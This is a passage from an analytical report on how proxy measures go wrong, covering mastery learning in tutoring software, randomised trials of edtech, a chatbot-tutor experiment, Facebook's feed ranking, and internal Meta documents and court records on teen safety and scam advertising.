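Eight pupils often gamed the software and averaged 44% on a test after the lesson. Another 24 pupils, who had known just as little beforehand but never gamed it, averaged 68%. With only eight frequent gamers, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The wider sample provides firmer evidence, because gaming went with lower scores even after Baker and colleagues allowed for earlier knowledge and general achievement. Pupils spent almost four times as long chatting about other things as gaming, but chatting had no significant relation to scores, so lost time is unlikely to fully explain the gamers' lower scores. *Do Performance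 Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* describes a later analysis that found two groups of gamers, one of which still learned despite gaming.

Knowledge tracing has some protection against gaming. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of course notes, only the first attempt at each question counts, and the software usually treats a request for help as a wrong answer. Clicking through every option therefore does not directly raise the estimate of what the pupil knows. But the model still assumes that each exercise has a chance of teaching the pupil, which is doubtful if the pupil only copied the solution from a hint.

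Pupils get around the first-attempt rule too. In Education Next's *The Practice Problem*, Jonathan Regino, who supervises maths teaching in a small Pennsylvania district, said older pupils had noticed that questions repeated on IXL, a widely used practice program. They photographed the questions, rushed through them once and scored 100% the second time.

Penalties for using hints make a score harder to fake, but they can also discourage pupils from getting help. Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* describes a classroom where the software offered videos that explained difficult ideas, but few pupils watched them because each video counted as a hint and lost them points.

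Improving lessons may reduce gaming more than penalising pupils does. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* cites a study of a year's data from 22 algebra lessons in which features of the lessons explained more of the variation in gaming than characteristics of the pupils did. Gaming was more common in abstract or ambiguous lessons, which developers can rewrite without knowing the pupils' motives.

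### Too much practice, or practice that leads nowhere

Under the mastery rule, the software continues until the pupil passes, but some pupils never do. Beck and Gong (2013), in *Wheel-Spinning*, named the problem after a car stuck in snow. They counted a pupil as wheel-spinning on a skill after ten exercises without mastery. This happened in about 31% of pupil-skill pairs in an algebra version of Cognitive Tutor, and 38% in ASSISTments, a free maths homework program.

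In these cases the proxy is accurate, because the estimate is low and the pupil has not learned the skill. The mistake is to respond with more of the same exercises. A parent in Minnesota told Education Next that an IXL assignment could take 20 minutes for a child who was good at it and three hours for one who was not. Her son responded by guessing. *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors* (Rodrigo and Beck, 2014) found signs among 116 students in the Philippines that wheel-spinning causes gaming, although this was inferred from observations, not an experiment. If this is right, some pupils who get stuck will start guessing and eventually pass by luck, and the software will wrongly record that they have mastered the skill.

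Other pupils keep practising long after they have learned the skill. In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues cite an estimate that over-practice can make up as much as 58% of all practice in a poorly tuned system. Beck and Rodrigo were surprised at how few pupils using a program about scatterplots were still working towards mastery by the ninth exercise.

A higher threshold reduces false mastery but adds to over-practice, so a developer needs to know how much the extra practice helps. Zhang and colleagues analysed data from Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in several African countries use through WhatsApp. Rori gives everyone ten questions per lesson, so many pupils practise well beyond the usual threshold. Those who finished a lesson with a mastery estimate of at least 0.98 got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, compared with 69% for those who finished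 between 0.95 and 0.98. Adjusting for differences between pupils and between problems reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to 4. The stronger pupils would probably have done better in the next lesson anyway, so even the smaller gap may overstate the value of a higher threshold.

### Forgetting, and an experiment on the threshold

The original form of knowledge tracing assumes that pupils never forget. ALEKS, a McGraw Hill program with more than 7 million users, checks whether pupils forget. It uses a points system instead of knowledge tracing. A right answer earns one point, or two if it directly follows another right answer, and a wrong answer usually subtracts one. Mastery of a topic requires three or five points, depending on the pupil's results in an initial test. A pupil can reach three points with two right answers in a row, and five points with three.

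Later, the software tests the pupil on recent work and adds one question on a randomly chosen topic. The answer does not affect the pupil's result, so it gives the company a measure of retention that the pupil has no reason to inflate and the software is not optimised to raise.

Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, who all work for ALEKS, used this question to compare the two thresholds in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*. From April 2023 to November 2024, the software assigned a random 5% of topics to the lower threshold and another 5% to the higher one. The experiment covered almost 33 million attempts to learn a topic and about 1.4 million answers to the random questions. The last row of the table combines the other three.

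| | Three points | Five points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of topics mastered | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| Average time per topic | 5.1 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Right answers to the later random question | 61% | 63% |
| Topics mastered and later answered correctly, per hour | 5.8 | 4.5 |

Pupils got nearly four in ten "mastered" topics wrong when the software asked again. Some of these errors were slips, but many were probably due to forgetting, since the share of right answers fell from 70–80% soon after the lesson to about 60% weeks later. The stricter threshold helped very little, with an advantage of just under 3 percentage points in the first week and 1 to 2 points after six weeks. For pupils who began a topic with a wrong answer or by reading the explanation, the advantage was larger at first, about 4 points, but it also shrank.

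The lower threshold looks like the better use of an hour, though the calculation is inconclusive because it omits the benefit that a firmer grasp of one topic may bring to later ones. Still, a developer who wants learners to retain what they learn would probably do better to have them review old topics later than to require one more right answer on the first day.

Because the random question comes from the same software and takes the same form as the exercises, it cannot show whether the pupil could solve the problem on paper, or recognise which method a problem needs when nothing on the screen gives a clue. Dylan Kane, a maths teacher in Colorado, told Education Next that he prefers to write his own practice problems because ALEKS cannot mix problems from several units. Corbett and Anderson saw a similar failure among their programming students. Some had apparently learned rules that worked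 on the simple lists of symbols in the early exercises but failed on lists that contained other lists.

### Randomised trials against ordinary teaching

Researchers test whether pupils learn more with the software by randomly assigning schools to use it or not and giving everyone an outside test. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this for Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a full course that combines software with lessons from a teacher. According to EdSurge's *The Nature of Big Edtech Research* (2013), the trial covered 17,000 pupils over two years.

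In the first year, students in schools that used Cognitive Tutor Algebra I did no better than those in control schools, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. In the second year, high-school students who used the software scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016) reports that the students sat a commercial algebra exam and that the high-school results cover 5,328 students in the first year and 5,738 in the second. This government review gave the trial its highest rating for quality.

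Sales and Pane (2018) found in the software's logs that students often moved on without reaching mastery and took units out of order. Students did so substantially more in the second year, when the effect was larger, so the improvement did not come from closer adherence to the mastery rule. Perhaps teachers had learned when to overrule the software, or had fitted it better to their lessons, but two years are too few to tell. The trial clearly provides evidence about a whole course with a teacher in charge, and only indirect evidence about the mastery estimate.

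ASSISTments leaves even more to the teacher, who chooses the problems, while the software marks them, gives hints and reports the results. In Maine, Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues randomly assigned 43 schools, with about 2,850 seventh-graders, to use ASSISTments or not. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (2016) reports that pupils in the ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on an end-of-year standardised test, and that those who had started with low scores gained most. Mingyu Feng of the research organisation WestEd led a replication in 63 schools in North Carolina. The pandemic closed the schools before the end-of-year test, but a year later the pupils who had used ASSISTments were 0.10 standard deviations ahead on the state test. These are among the best results in the field for a free program, and its algorithm does very little optimising.

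Khan Academy, a non-profit known for its free video lessons, has published the result of a randomised trial in 18 schools. The two-year effect was about 0.06 standard deviations for everyone assigned to use Khan Academy. The organisation notes that 14 of the 18 schools used at least one other learning program in their control groups, so the trial measured how much Khan Academy added to what the schools would otherwise have done. That is the relevant comparison for a school choosing between products.

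Trials like these are expensive because they often assign whole schools, rather than individual pupils, to each group. Suppose that 5% of the variance in scores lies between schools and that each school contributes 100 pupils. By the usual rule, a trial needs about 24 schools per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 260 for an effect of 0.06. If researchers could assign pupils individually, they would need 400 pupils per group for the larger effect and 4,400 for the smaller.

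### The "5 percent problem"

Companies more often publish results for pupils who used the product as recommended. Laurence Holt, an adviser to the education non-profit XQ Institute, collected several such figures in *The 5 Percent Problem*. The table also includes a more recent study, *Impact of Zearn Math on Student Achievement in VA* (Huang, Khanani and Walters, 2025), and the Khan Academy trial.

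| Product | Effect, in standard deviations | Pupils the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zearn, 2025 | 0.34 | Those who did three or more lessons a week |
| Khan Academy, 2022 | 0.26 | Those who used it for at least 30 minutes a week |
| i-Ready, 2019 | 0.22 | Those who used it as recommended |
| DreamBox, 2016 | 0.20 | Those who used it as recommended |
| IXL, 2023 | 0.14 | Those who used it as recommended |
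| Khan Academy, randomised trial | 0.06 | Everyone assigned to it |

In the 2022 Khan Academy study, which covered 99 school districts, only 4.7% of pupils reached 30 minutes of use a week. If those pupils gained 0.26 standard deviations and the others gained nothing, the average gain per pupil was about 0.01 standard deviations (0.26 × 0.047).

Even the gain among the 4.7% may not come from the software. Pupils who practise every week without much prompting tend to be more motivated, or to have more determined teachers, and might have improved as much with paper worksheets. A study of Zearn in Virginia matched about 7,500 consistent users with similar pupils who used it little or not at all. This is better than no comparison, but past scores do not measure how hard a pupil is willing to work this year. In the Facebook advertising studies, even adjusting for thousands of characteristics per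 user failed to correct for this kind of selection.

The companies and their defenders reply that software, like a drug, should not be blamed for failing people who do not use it. This is a fair way to judge the software, but a school pays for all its pupils and needs to know how all of them do. Another reply is that use depends largely on schools. The DreamBox study found that differences in use had more to do with teachers and schools than with pupils' preferences. This makes pupils' own motivation a less likely explanation for the gains, though a teacher who gets a class to practise every week may be a better teacher in other ways.

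Curriculum Associates, which makes i-Ready, says that about 60% of pupils in the early grades and 40% in middle school practise for the recommended time, according to Education Next. These figures are much higher than those in Horn (2024), *The solution for the ‘other 95 percent’ to learn math*, which read Holt's evidence as showing that roughly 5% of pupils met the recommendation in each study. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since pupils need to practise for 30 to 49 minutes a week in only 18 of the 36 school weeks to count towards the i-Ready figures. "Five percent" is therefore a poor summary of the whole industry, but Holt's criticism applies to any result that leaves out a large share of the pupils.

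Khan Academy has moved some way towards Holt's position. In its account of the randomised trial, it presents the effect on everyone assigned as the headline number and calls it "the real one". Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* describes another study, of about 200,000 pupils who used the product for 10 to 15 minutes a week on average. That is less than Khan Academy recommends but much closer to what a school can expect.

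### Tutors that can give away the answer

A chatbot can solve most school exercises, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of knowledge. In the earlier example, three copied answers would raise the software's estimate from 0.10 to 0.98 while the pupil learned nothing.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After a lesson, pupils practised maths problems with their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version of the same model. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. All the pupils then took an exam on the same material without help.

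| | Practice score, relative to books and notes | Unaided exam score, relative to books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A company that judged the two chatbots by practice scores would have called both a success. The tutoring version seems to have prevented the harm, but a 127% gain in practice produced no detectable gain in the exam. Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem too. The unaided exam revealed it the same day and cost very little. The experiment covered only a few lessons, and both the models and pupils' habits have changed since, so the size of the effect may be different now. The same basic method, testing pupils again without the chatbot, can be used with any later model.

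### Who checks, who pays and who can act

State tests already give schools an independent measure of learning, while feeds have no such measure of their goal, but the results arrive slowly. In the 20 months in which ALEKS recorded 33 million attempts to learn a topic, a state test would have produced one or two results per pupil. The designers of a course with several hundred topics also cannot use a yearly test of 50 questions to find out which mastery estimates are wrong. The scores usually go to schools and state governments, while the company holds the record of every click. The Virginia study of Zearn showed that usage can be linked to statewide test data, but it did this to evaluate the product, not to correct the software's estimates.

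The best monitoring therefore combines a quick internal check, such as the random question in ALEKS, with an occasional outside trial. McGraw Hill's own staff ran the ALEKS experiment, and it cost little because the software was already collecting the answers. The Institute of Education Sciences used public money to fund the large trials of Cognitive Tutor and ASSISTments, and the US Navy's research office funded Corbett and Anderson's early study. A company has little reason to pay for a large trial if its customers accept results for recommended users only. American federal rules encourage this. Schools that spend certain federal funds on a program need evidence from at least 300 students, but according to Holt the rules do not specify what share of all the pupils those 300 must be.

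Products change faster than researchers can test them. The Cognitive Tutor study began in 2006, and its results came out in 2013. What Works Clearinghouse's 2026 review again found that the trial met the highest standard, but a school that reads the review is learning about software that is nearly two decades old. ALEKS also changed between its researchers' first study of the thresholds, published in 2022, and the later experiment, and they give those changes as a possible reason for differences between the results.

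A district can stop buying a product, and a teacher can ignore it, as Kane has done with the ALEKS licence his school paid for. Regino found from his district's data that only second-graders seemed to benefit from IXL. Users of a feed can leave it too, but they have no one who can see everyone's results and decide on their behalf. Schools cannot, however, change the mastery threshold or the guessing parameter, and the engineers who can may never see the test scores.

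Holt suggests that schools could pay only for the time pupils spend on a program. This would give companies a reason to care about the other 95%, but also the same incentive to maximise screen time as companies that run feeds. Raymond Pierce, who heads the Southern Education Foundation, would go further and pay only for growth in achievement. Companies would then want to see test scores as soon as possible. They would also have a reason to teach to the test, and schools would need another measure to detect this.

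## Internal documents and court records on feeds and scam advertising

The people who run feeds and ad auctions often see evidence about their goals, but outsiders learn how they responded to it mainly from leaked documents and court records. Unlike most published experiments, a memo can show what staff measured, who received the result and what a manager decided.

Somebody selected this evidence for a purpose, which weakens it. Leakers choose documents that trouble them, and lawyers choose those that help their case. Gizmodo, which published some of Facebook's leaked papers on ranking, called them an "unfiltered, if fragmented" look at the company's work. People have little reason to leak a memo about a problem that a company measured and quietly fixed. Such documents can therefore show that a company knew about a problem and did not act, but not how often this happens. Testimony is somewhat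 better, because the company's own lawyers can question the witness too.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed a large set of internal documents. Many concerned a change to the feed that began when engagement fell. Metz of CNN Business reports that in late 2017 users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less. That December, staff planned to rank the feed by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", which gave points for each kind of interaction and took account of the relationship between the people involved. Facebook launched the metric in early 2018.

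The table combines weights from *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, with the earlier emoji weight that Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5, cut to between 0 and 2 by September 2020 |
| Reshare | 5 in January 2018 |
| Comment | 15 to 30 in January 2018, depending partly on length |

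In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. The Wall Street Journal (2021) describes one of his examples, a BuzzFeed list of things that white people say. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 15 points per comment and one per like, those comments would be worth as much as 240,000 likes. Facebook's ranking gave furious comments as many points as friendly ones. According to Nikita Bier, X's ranking still had this fault in 2026.

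Peretti was not neutral, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, but Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions. They found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it brought comments and reactions. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," they wrote, as quoted in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). Parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India told Facebook that the change had "forced them to skew negative", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*.

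In a reply published by the Brazilian news outlet Canal Meio, Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had tested several versions of the metric before launch. Those tests were unlikely to reveal this problem, because a publisher writes for its whole audience and has little reason to change its posts while a new ranking reaches only a small test group. The incentive to write provocative posts appears after launch, when the ranking favours them in everyone's feed. A comparison with a holdout group kept on the old ranking would also miss much of the effect, because those users would see the same angrier posts.

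Facebook adopted some fixes. From the spring of 2020, about a year and a half after Peretti's email, it may have given less weight to predicted interactions on civic and health topics, and it later cut the emoji weights. But according to Newser's summary of the Journal's report, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg resisted other proposals because he worried they would reduce engagement.

The emoji weights caused a separate dispute. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Merrill and Oremus implied Facebook had set out to reward anger, when it had given all five new emojis the same weight. That objection is fair. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed. This argument is weaker, because the totals do not show which posts benefited. "Angry" reactions could be rare overall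 and still decide the ranking of political posts, and Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that they dominated many pages. Facebook eventually set the weight of "angry" to zero.

Facebook's broader defence was that partisan divisions have a long history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the ranking divided society, which the 2020 election experiments do not support either, but not to the researchers' narrower finding about which posts the ranking rewarded.

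### What the 2026 trial revealed about research on teenagers

In 2023, 29 states sued Meta over child safety and privacy, and four of them went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. One exhibit was a presentation that Instagram's designers had prepared in July 2023 for Adam Mosseri, who runs the app. According to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, a draft showed that the audience for content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders was two and a half times bigger among teenagers than among adults. The draft also showed that teenagers saw content Instagram considered unfit to recommend to them at a rate 1.5 times higher than adults did.

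A company lawyer told the designers to remove these figures to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information". Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026) reports that the staff's messages also mentioned "litigation risk" and avoiding "more facebook files", apparently a reference to the Wall Street Journal's series on Haugen's documents.

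Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that nobody had told him to "hide data from leadership" before. But he also said he eventually got permission to pass on the figures orally and that the presentation linked to the full reports. He called the presentation the "catalyst" for Instagram's teen accounts, which have stricter default settings. The lawyer's instruction may therefore have done more to keep the figures off the slides than to keep them from executives.

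Mosseri testified on 25 August that the instruction was "news to me" and that he could not recall ever asking his staff to tell him less, according to ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026). That may well be true. Subordinates can filter what reaches an executive without being asked, and the executive cannot act on a figure left in a linked report.

The states also questioned Mosseri about Take a Break, a feature launched in 2021 that prompts users to pause after scrolling for a while. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that, according to an internal document, only 1.8% of teenagers used it at one point. Around the launch, Mosseri had written publicly that more than 90% of those who switched it on kept it on. He agreed that Meta had never disclosed the 1.8% figure. If both figures describe the same group,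 about 1.6% of teenagers had switched the feature on and kept it on. Learning-software companies report results in much the same way when they count only the pupils who used the product as recommended.

The figure is uncertain. Fogu doubted it, and a former Meta data scientist, George Volichenko, testified that at first only 0.165% of teenagers chose to take a ten-minute break. Mosseri said the feature "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and pointed out that Meta made it the default for teen accounts in late 2024. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* summarises the states' argument that Meta built safety features, found that they did not work, kept quiet and shipped an effective version only under legal pressure. The new default came a year after the states sued, which is consistent with this argument but also with Meta slowly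 improving its product anyway.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to deliver features for well-being and safety, and that only Zuckerberg could change this (Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026)). A former engineer said that pay was tied to keeping children online (Ortutay's *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (2026)). If so, Meta had strengthened the incentive for the measurable part of the job, which is unwise in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model when the rest is hard to measure.

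Meta calls the states' claims "unsubstantiated" and says they offered no proof that anyone was misled. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to settle on 26 August, before the jury could decide.

More documents became public in October, after the judge rejected Meta's claim that lawyer–client privilege protected them. They show that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Refusing to run a study is different from hiding its result, and a company can have good reasons to refuse, such as a flawed study design. Without details of the proposals, the refusals are only weak evidence that Meta was avoiding finding out the answer.

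The same documents describe a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who has linked social media to worsening mental health. One executive hoped for a critical article from a writer who was probably the statistician Andrew Gelman, but Gelman says Meta never contacted him about Haidt (Heer, 2026, *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*). The documents establish what executives wanted, but not whether they acted on it.

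### How much fraud Meta thought it was showing

The advertising record is more detailed. In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of articles based on four years of documents from Meta's finance, safety, engineering and lobbying teams. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them. Meta's staff had produced these estimates:

| What staff estimated | Estimate |
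|---|---|
| Share of 2024 revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods | 10.1%, about 16 billion dollars |
| "Higher risk" scam ads shown to users | 15 billion a day |
| Yearly revenue from those higher-risk ads | 7 billion dollars |
| Share of successful scams in the United States that involved Meta's platforms | One third |

Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the company later found a lower figure, but he did not disclose it. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, points out that Meta would still be earning billions a year from scam ads if the true figure were well below $16 billion. Stone also said the estimate had helped Meta plan its spending against fraud. This is plausible, since a company has little reason to calculate such an embarrassing figure unless someone wants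 to use it.

The ad auction favours ads that a user is likely to click on, so the people most at risk, those who have clicked on a scam ad, will probably see more scams. Meta's tools can also improve the ads. When the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed a test ad promising returns of 10% a week, the software suggested ten variants, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It offered to test them all and spend the money on the ones that performed best. The software is designed to find the wording that gets the most response, which helps a fraudster as much as an honest business.

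### The rules for acting on a suspicion

Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and the company bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. If the estimates are accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% are frauds, and Meta bans none of them. If the only options are banning and doing nothing, a 95% threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as harmful as letting a fraudster continue (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Better software would raise some advertisers' estimates above 95%, but Meta could also ban more advertisers by lowering the threshold, which would need no new measurement.

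Meta charges suspected fraudsters more for ads if they fall below the threshold. Suppose a scam ad has a total value of 20 cents in the auction, its nearest rival has 12, and Meta deducts 5 cents for suspicion. The scam ad still wins, by 15 cents to 12, but under a second-price rule it pays 17 cents instead of 12. A scam ad worth 16 cents would drop to 11 and lose. Meta therefore shows fewer scam ads but earns more from each one that still wins. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that both scam reports and total ad revenue fell in tests, so the penalty was apparently not a way to make money overall.

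Meta tolerated more fraud flags from big spenders. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 without being blocked. One employee, who apparently could not remove advertisers, began to circulate a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most complaints. Colleagues praised the report, but when Reuters checked five accounts from one edition, two were still live more than six months later.

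### A limit of 0.15% of revenue

In February 2025, Meta staff wrote that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue in the first half of the year. That came to about $135 million. Meta estimated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, so the permitted loss was less than 4% of that income.

This comparison makes the limit look tighter than it was. When Meta blocks an ad, the next bidder takes the slot, so Meta loses only the difference in revenue between the two ads. If other advertisers replaced 90% of the lost revenue, the team could have removed ads worth $1.35 billion before reaching the limit. But the limit also covered honest ads that the team blocked by mistake.

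Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge told staff, "Let's be cautious," and "We have specific revenue guardrails," so the team had reason to treat the figure as a limit. Companies usually use guardrail metrics to keep the pursuit of revenue from harming users, but this one kept the safety team's work from reducing revenue.

Meta expected fines of up to 1 billion dollars, but according to a November 2024 document, its revenue from the riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denies that this is company policy. Meta did plan to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027, which would still be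 more than half the 2024 share.

### The team that halved the problem in China

Meta's sales to Chinese advertisers, who target users abroad, reached $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams and other banned ads. According to Indicator, an earlier internal study had found that nearly 30% of ads from China-based advertisers broke at least one policy.

| Time | Share of China revenue from banned ads | What Meta did |
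|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 19% | Set up a China-focused anti-fraud team |
| End of 2024 | 9% | Paused the team's work, then disbanded it |
| Mid-2025 | 16% | Aimed to keep China's share of global harm steady |

A cut of ten percentage points is worth about 1.8 billion dollars a year, or 1.1% of Meta's total revenue. Even if replacement ads recovered some of that money, the amount suggests why a team with a limit of 0.15% might not have repeated the result.

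According to a document from late 2024, the pause came after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. Half of the $240 million in annual advertising from newly approved agencies turned out to break Meta's rules, and the company soon reimposed the freeze. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure but told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. He also wrote on Meta's Threads that the teams had doubled their target for reducing fraud (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Both accounts could be partly true, since Meta could have pursued a global target while losing ground in China, which supplies a quarter of its banned ads.

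An episode from May 2025 is harder to explain as a change of focus. Staff found 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month, mostly through partners that had extra protection from enforcement. When asked whether Meta would punish those partners, one employee said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The safety team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the total, and wanted to check that the colleagues responsible for ad growth did not object. Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

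### Meta's evidence of progress, and the lawsuits

Stone's main evidence of improvement is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% in 18 months. That could reflect a large fall in scams, fewer people reporting them, or both. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Staff hoped to bring that down to 75%. If users learned that reporting was pointless and became half as likely to do it, reports would halve with no change in fraud. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* raises a similar doubt and notes that no platform publishes how common scams are. A better measure would be a regular random sample of the ads people see, judged by reviewers with no stake in the result.

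The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, followed by Santa Clara County in California in May 2026 and Rhode Island in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that Rhode Island wants the court to make Meta return its profits from the ads and to appoint a monitor. The state's examples include over 2,000 versions of an ad claiming that Alzheimer's could be reversed within 45 days.

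These suits add less evidence than one would expect from their number, because at least two rely on Reuters. Rhode Island's complaint draws on the Reuters documents, and the Virgin Islands' complaint repeatedly cites the Reuters reporting, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta is sued by U.S. Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). If the suits reach trial, Meta may have to produce its corrected revenue figure. In one scam-ad case, Meta has asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

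### Would more measurement have helped?

A measurement is useful to an organisation only if some possible result would change what it does. Suppose Meta had learned in early 2025 that banned ads made up 5% of its revenue rather than 10%. Removing them all would still have cost about 450 million dollars in half a year, even if replacement ads recovered 90% of the income. With a limit of 135 million, the team would have stopped at the same point either way. Better data could still have helped it choose which ads to remove first, but could not have let it remove them all within the limit.

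Taiwan's advertiser verification rule is close to a test of how Meta responds to a new obligation. Meta already knew that verifying advertisers' identities reduces fraud, and it could introduce verification in any country within six weeks. It had declined to do so worldwide because verification would cost an estimated 2 billion dollars and might reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. Taiwan then required platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened a fine of 180,000 dollars for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan, and the company complied.

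Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads fell by 96%. It also scanned ads with its own software and opened a reporting portal, so verification does not account for the whole drop. In Meta's own tests, verification reduced scam ads by at most 29%. When Meta blocked unverified ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in other countries, and staff noted that the harm would move with the revenue. A regulator that measured only Taiwan would have overestimated the benefit.

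Rob Leathern, who once led Facebook's work against deceptive ads, proposes a simpler rule for agencies, under which Meta would drop any partner whose share of banned ads stays above a set threshold for a quarter or a year. Meta already had the necessary data. With a fixed threshold, it would not have had to consult the growth team, but partners would have had a reason to spread bad ads across more accounts.

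In other cases, measurement was missing or poor. In 2022 Meta's staff complained of a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke its written rules. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", so any count of rule-breaking ads would have missed about three-quarters of these scams. At the Oakland trial, Fogu, who was responsible for the design of Take a Break, did not know the highest share of users who had ever adopted it.

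Meta also made an outside measure less reliable. Japanese regulators were searching its public Ad Library for scams, so staff identified the most popular search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Within a few months they could go four days without finding one. This was real enforcement, as Stone says, because the ads also disappeared from the platform, but it concentrated on the ads that regulators were likely to find. Staff described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". As a result, the searches no longer gave results representative of Meta's other ads. Japan did not impose the verification rules that Meta had feared, and the company adopted the method in other countries.

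Publicity and lawsuits can also discourage measurement. Mosseri complained in court about lawyers and reporters "taking small bits from much larger documents", and the designers' messages show that staff were already thinking about how their figures would look in public. A company can avoid the risk of leaking an estimate of its income from fraud by never making one. A law requiring companies to act on what they find would give them another reason not to measure, unless it also required them to do so.

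## Outside audits and legal duties to monitor

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the harm their systems may cause, and to undergo outside audits. In the United States, an August 2026 court order places Meta under an outside auditor. How useful such an arrangement is depends on whether anyone measures the goal or only compliance with rules, how often they measure it, whose data they use, and who has to act on the result.

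### The auditor in Meta's settlement

Meta ended the Oakland trial by settling with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge signed the agreement that same day, making it a consent judgment, which is a court order whose terms both sides have accepted. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but will pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years. About $5 billion of this depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap taking on similar obligations.

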